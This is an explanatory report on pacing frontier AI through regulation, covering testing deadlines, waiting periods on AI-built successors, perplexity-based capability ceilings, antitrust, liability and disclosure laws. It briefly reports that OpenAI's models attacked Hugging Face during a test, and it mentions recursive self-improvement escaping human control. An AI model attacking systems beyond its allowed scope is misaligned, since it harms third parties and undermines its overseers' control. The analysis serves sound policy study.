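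A developer could still get an unsafe model through a pass-or-fail test by trying repeatedly. If each version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a company that submits ten slightly different versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Private variants on Arena create the same problem, and a regulator could reduce it by counting every attempt.

None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, with one Republican among its sponsors. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. At their pace in the year to May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would launch about 36 models in those 18 months.

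How well a minimum works depends on the standard behind it, and companies and campaigners disagree about who should write that standard. In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", write it and to make independent audits mandatory. FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute both signed the letter although they publish safety rankings themselves, so they apparently do not expect rankings to be enough.

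Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous release than it is now. A weak minimum can do harm if it replaces a stronger one, which is why the coalition also asked Congress to let states go further.

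### When reviewers face a deadline

Companies will want any government reviewer to promise an answer by a fixed date. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish its reviews within set periods, such as six months for priority drugs.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after the FDA's review deadlines began, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times, and their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, that ratio would mean about 10% of the deadline drugs were.

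The estimate rests on very few withdrawals, so its margin of error runs from 1.3 to 27.8 times. In the same example, the share could be from under 3% to about 36%. Harder cases may also take longer to review and cause more trouble later, whatever the deadline. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after their deadlines, and some of the hardest cases should be among them.

FDA staff reported errors in the study's data and did not find a reliable link when they repeated the analysis with the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and three other researchers again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. The evidence that approvals bunch before deadlines is therefore stronger than the evidence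 on how much harm this causes.

The drug deadlines pressured the reviewer, but missing one did not automatically approve a drug. An AI law that let a model go on sale once the reviewer's time ran out would create much stronger pressure. Developers could increase that pressure by replacing the model with a new version halfway through the review. A regulator could prevent this by restarting the review period whenever the version changes and keeping the model off the market until the review produces a decision.

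A minimum testing period gives testers time without forcing them to decide, but a developer can let it pass without doing much work. Qi's warning about waiting periods also applies if the rule stops a developer from fixing what the testers find.

### A shared waiting period

A speed limit would affect how quickly one model leads to the next, while a minimum standard affects each model separately. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a limit among five principles for AI legislation. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control.

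A proposed legal rule would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic launched a major model every 48 days on average in the year to May 2026. If each of those models had been a large enough advance, a new wait would have begun before the previous one ended.

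The rule would not directly delay any release. A developer could sell a model the day after finishing it, as long as its own researchers did not use it to build the next one. The wait could lead developers to release models earlier, because selling a model would be the main way to profit from it during those months. A waiting period therefore also needs a testing rule, and Amodei's other principles include mandatory tests.

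Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security researchers may still use it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days to that period. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months if the developer made no progress while waiting, but it would make some because its staff and older models would keep working.

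A developer could also avoid the wait by advancing in several small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also describe capability research as safety research, since better tools for finding errors in a model's work can serve both. Amodei's plan includes outside evaluators, modelled on bank supervisors, with almost the same access as employees. They would be much more likely than an outside auditor without that access to notice that a team was using the wrong model.

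According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the wait and a six-week delay to its next model. This doesn't support the view that investors always penalise a company for slowing down, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, because they may have welcomed something else.

### A shared ceiling on capability

OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable models may become. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to agree on a series of thresholds. To pass one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Constantin reports that they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind.

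Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probability p_i to the piece of text that actually comes next, its average loss over n pieces is

loss = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_n) / n,

and its perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Lower is better.

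The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for loss on internal code that the company keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, equivalent to a perplexity of 2.7. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss reached about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore correspond to a large change in ability, so a limit based on loss would have to be precise.

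Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss figures, but listed several drawbacks. Each company measures loss on its own code, so nobody can compare the results. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on a broader capability index that Kaplan uses. A limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan says "may be a more dangerous path".

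In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with downloadable weights, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did at the frontier (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behaved the same way, progress that now takes a year would take just under two. Ivanov doubts the figure would carry over exactly, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

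A ceiling also gives a developer whose model is near the limit a reason to make it look weaker, whereas on Arena developers want their models to look as strong as possible. The developer could do so by testing the model on harder code. A common test set under outside control would remove that option, but companies would have to let outsiders run their unreleased models.

Publishing perplexity might also create another ranking. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who accepts that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of "model IQ", a phrase that seems likely to encourage comparison.

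The limits could still shift some of the competition toward safety work. According to Kaplan, each developer would stay below a limit until its ability to monitor its own models reached a milestone. The first to reach the milestone could move ahead, so safety work would give a company a competitive advantage. Companies would also have a reason to claim they had reached the milestone before they had. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so as of December 2026 the limit would not yet delay any model.

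### Whether shared limits protect the leaders

Critics see these proposals as a way for large companies to protect themselves. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they can slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

The cost of complying is one reason to take the criticism seriously. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, they would consume 10% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% at one that earns $50 billion. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would exempt small developers but not the newcomers most likely to challenge the leaders.

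A ceiling on capability would stop the leader while followers catch up, so the leader may lose more than they do. But once several companies reach the ceiling, no newcomer can overtake them by building a better model. Companies would then compete on price, service and reputation, which are harder for a new company to match. The ceiling would weaken the incentive to be first, but it might also make commercial leadership more secure.

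Companies that agree among themselves to slow down also risk breaking the law. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, describes a class action that four subscribers to AI services filed in September 2026. The subscribers say the agreement took shape largely on 12 September, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less, but they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

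The plaintiffs also cite as evidence of collusion the July letter, in which employees argued for government help on the grounds that competitive pressure kept their companies from slowing down alone. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei had recognised the legal risk and asked the government to mediate "or at least enable" talks between companies.

Competition law treats technical standards much more leniently than agreements to hold back. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), from his newsletter The Monopoly Problem, competition law scholar Herbert Hovenkamp expects courts to reject a bare agreement to restrain innovation unless they find the threat from AI overwhelming. He argues that competitors would choose the pace that earned them the most, which would almost certainly be slower than the best pace for everyone else.

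Courts usually accept safety standards from a properly run industry body. For example, a federal appeals court upheld an industry body's construction standards for commercial refrigerators because they were reasonable and did not discriminate. But members can abuse the process. Makers of steel electrical conduit once organised votes within a fire-safety association to keep out plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. Large AI companies could similarly write a standard that only closed models can meet.

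Gan draws a similar line between safety standards and agreements on prices or output. A law that sets the limits would carry even less legal risk for the companies, because they would be obeying it instead of agreeing with one another. It would also bind developers that refused to join an agreement. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

### Making failures cost more

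Under liability rules, the developer still chooses the release date but pays for more of the harm that a hurried launch causes. In the earlier example, failures cost outsiders three times as much as they cost the developer, and the developer tests for 15 days. If it had to pay for half of the outsiders' losses, it would test for 21 days. A regulator would not have to choose the tests, which helps when nobody yet knows which tests work best.

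The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to fit cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked during a test. It fits less well when a criminal deliberately uses a model to commit fraud. In Europe, new product liability rules apply to software, including AI, that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. They let people claim for injury and some other losses from a defective product without proving that its maker was careless.

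Liability takes effect slowly compared with the competition it is meant to influence. A company may win customers in the first weeks after a launch and face a verdict years later, when different executives are in charge. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss. In a catastrophe, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and liability beyond that amount would not deter it further.

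Insurance could impose some of the cost earlier. Hovenkamp notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that fail to meet an industry standard. An AI developer that needed insurance before launch would have to satisfy the insurer while the developer could still change the launch date.

Liability can also discourage the testing it is supposed to encourage. A company that finds a danger and launches anyway leaves a record that plaintiffs can use against it, and it can avoid creating that record by not testing. A legal duty to run certain tests would remove this advantage of not testing.

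### Publishing what developers tested, and when

American rules already in force mostly concern disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | Not required |
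| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Reporting required | Every year from 2028 |

SB 53 could change when companies publish their safety results. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks in that report. Publishing everything weeks after launch, as Google and xAI did with their model cards in 2025, could now break the law.

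The fines are small compared with the possible rewards. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's law has the same maximum for a first violation. In the earlier example, one extra point on a leaderboard is worth $2 million. However, a public finding that a company broke a safety law might cost it much more than the fine, especially if it sells to cautious businesses.

Developers can also comply without revealing much. SB 53 requires large developers to report a model's release date and how far outside evaluators were involved, but not how long the evaluators had the model or which version they tested. The state laws focus on catastrophic risks, so a company can still try 27 variants on Arena and disclose only one.

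Audits could check some of what companies leave out. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Hashim and colleagues report that the government has set a 31 December deadline for hiring the auditors.

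Gan points out that the accord has no penalties, sets no limit on speed and does not require companies to publish the audits. A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor could also pick a lenient one. Auditors who compete for the work may have a reason to be quick and agreeable. A regulator could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors to companies.

Even good audits may not slow a race among AI developers. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive, developers speed up, which offsets 26% to 34% of the safety gain.

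Requiring developers to publish testing dates would be a modest addition to these laws. For each major test, a developer would give the start and end dates, the version it tested and the date it froze the version that customers received. It could identify each version with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's files. An auditor could then check whether the tested and released models were the same. Filters and instructions outside those files would need their own fingerprints.

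Such a duty would make it harder to pass off tests of an early snapshot as tests of the final model. If it also required developers to report how many versions they had tried, it would expose selective submission. It would affect release dates indirectly, because a company planning to launch three days after its last safety test would know that customers and journalists could see how short the gap was.

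Companies could make a test look longer by starting it early and leaving it idle, so auditors would need to see the hours of work or computing spent on it. Publishing the dates could also give rivals a better idea of how quickly a developer moves from training to launch. Publishing them only when the model is released would keep that information from influencing the current launch.

Over time, the dates would also let researchers measure whether rivals' launches shorten testing. Suppose testing lasts 30 days on average, with a standard deviation of 10 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-day cut, researchers would need about 16 launches that followed a rival's and 16 that did not. The four leading companies would produce that many in about 16 months. Detecting a five-day cut would take about 63 launches of each kind, or about five years of records.
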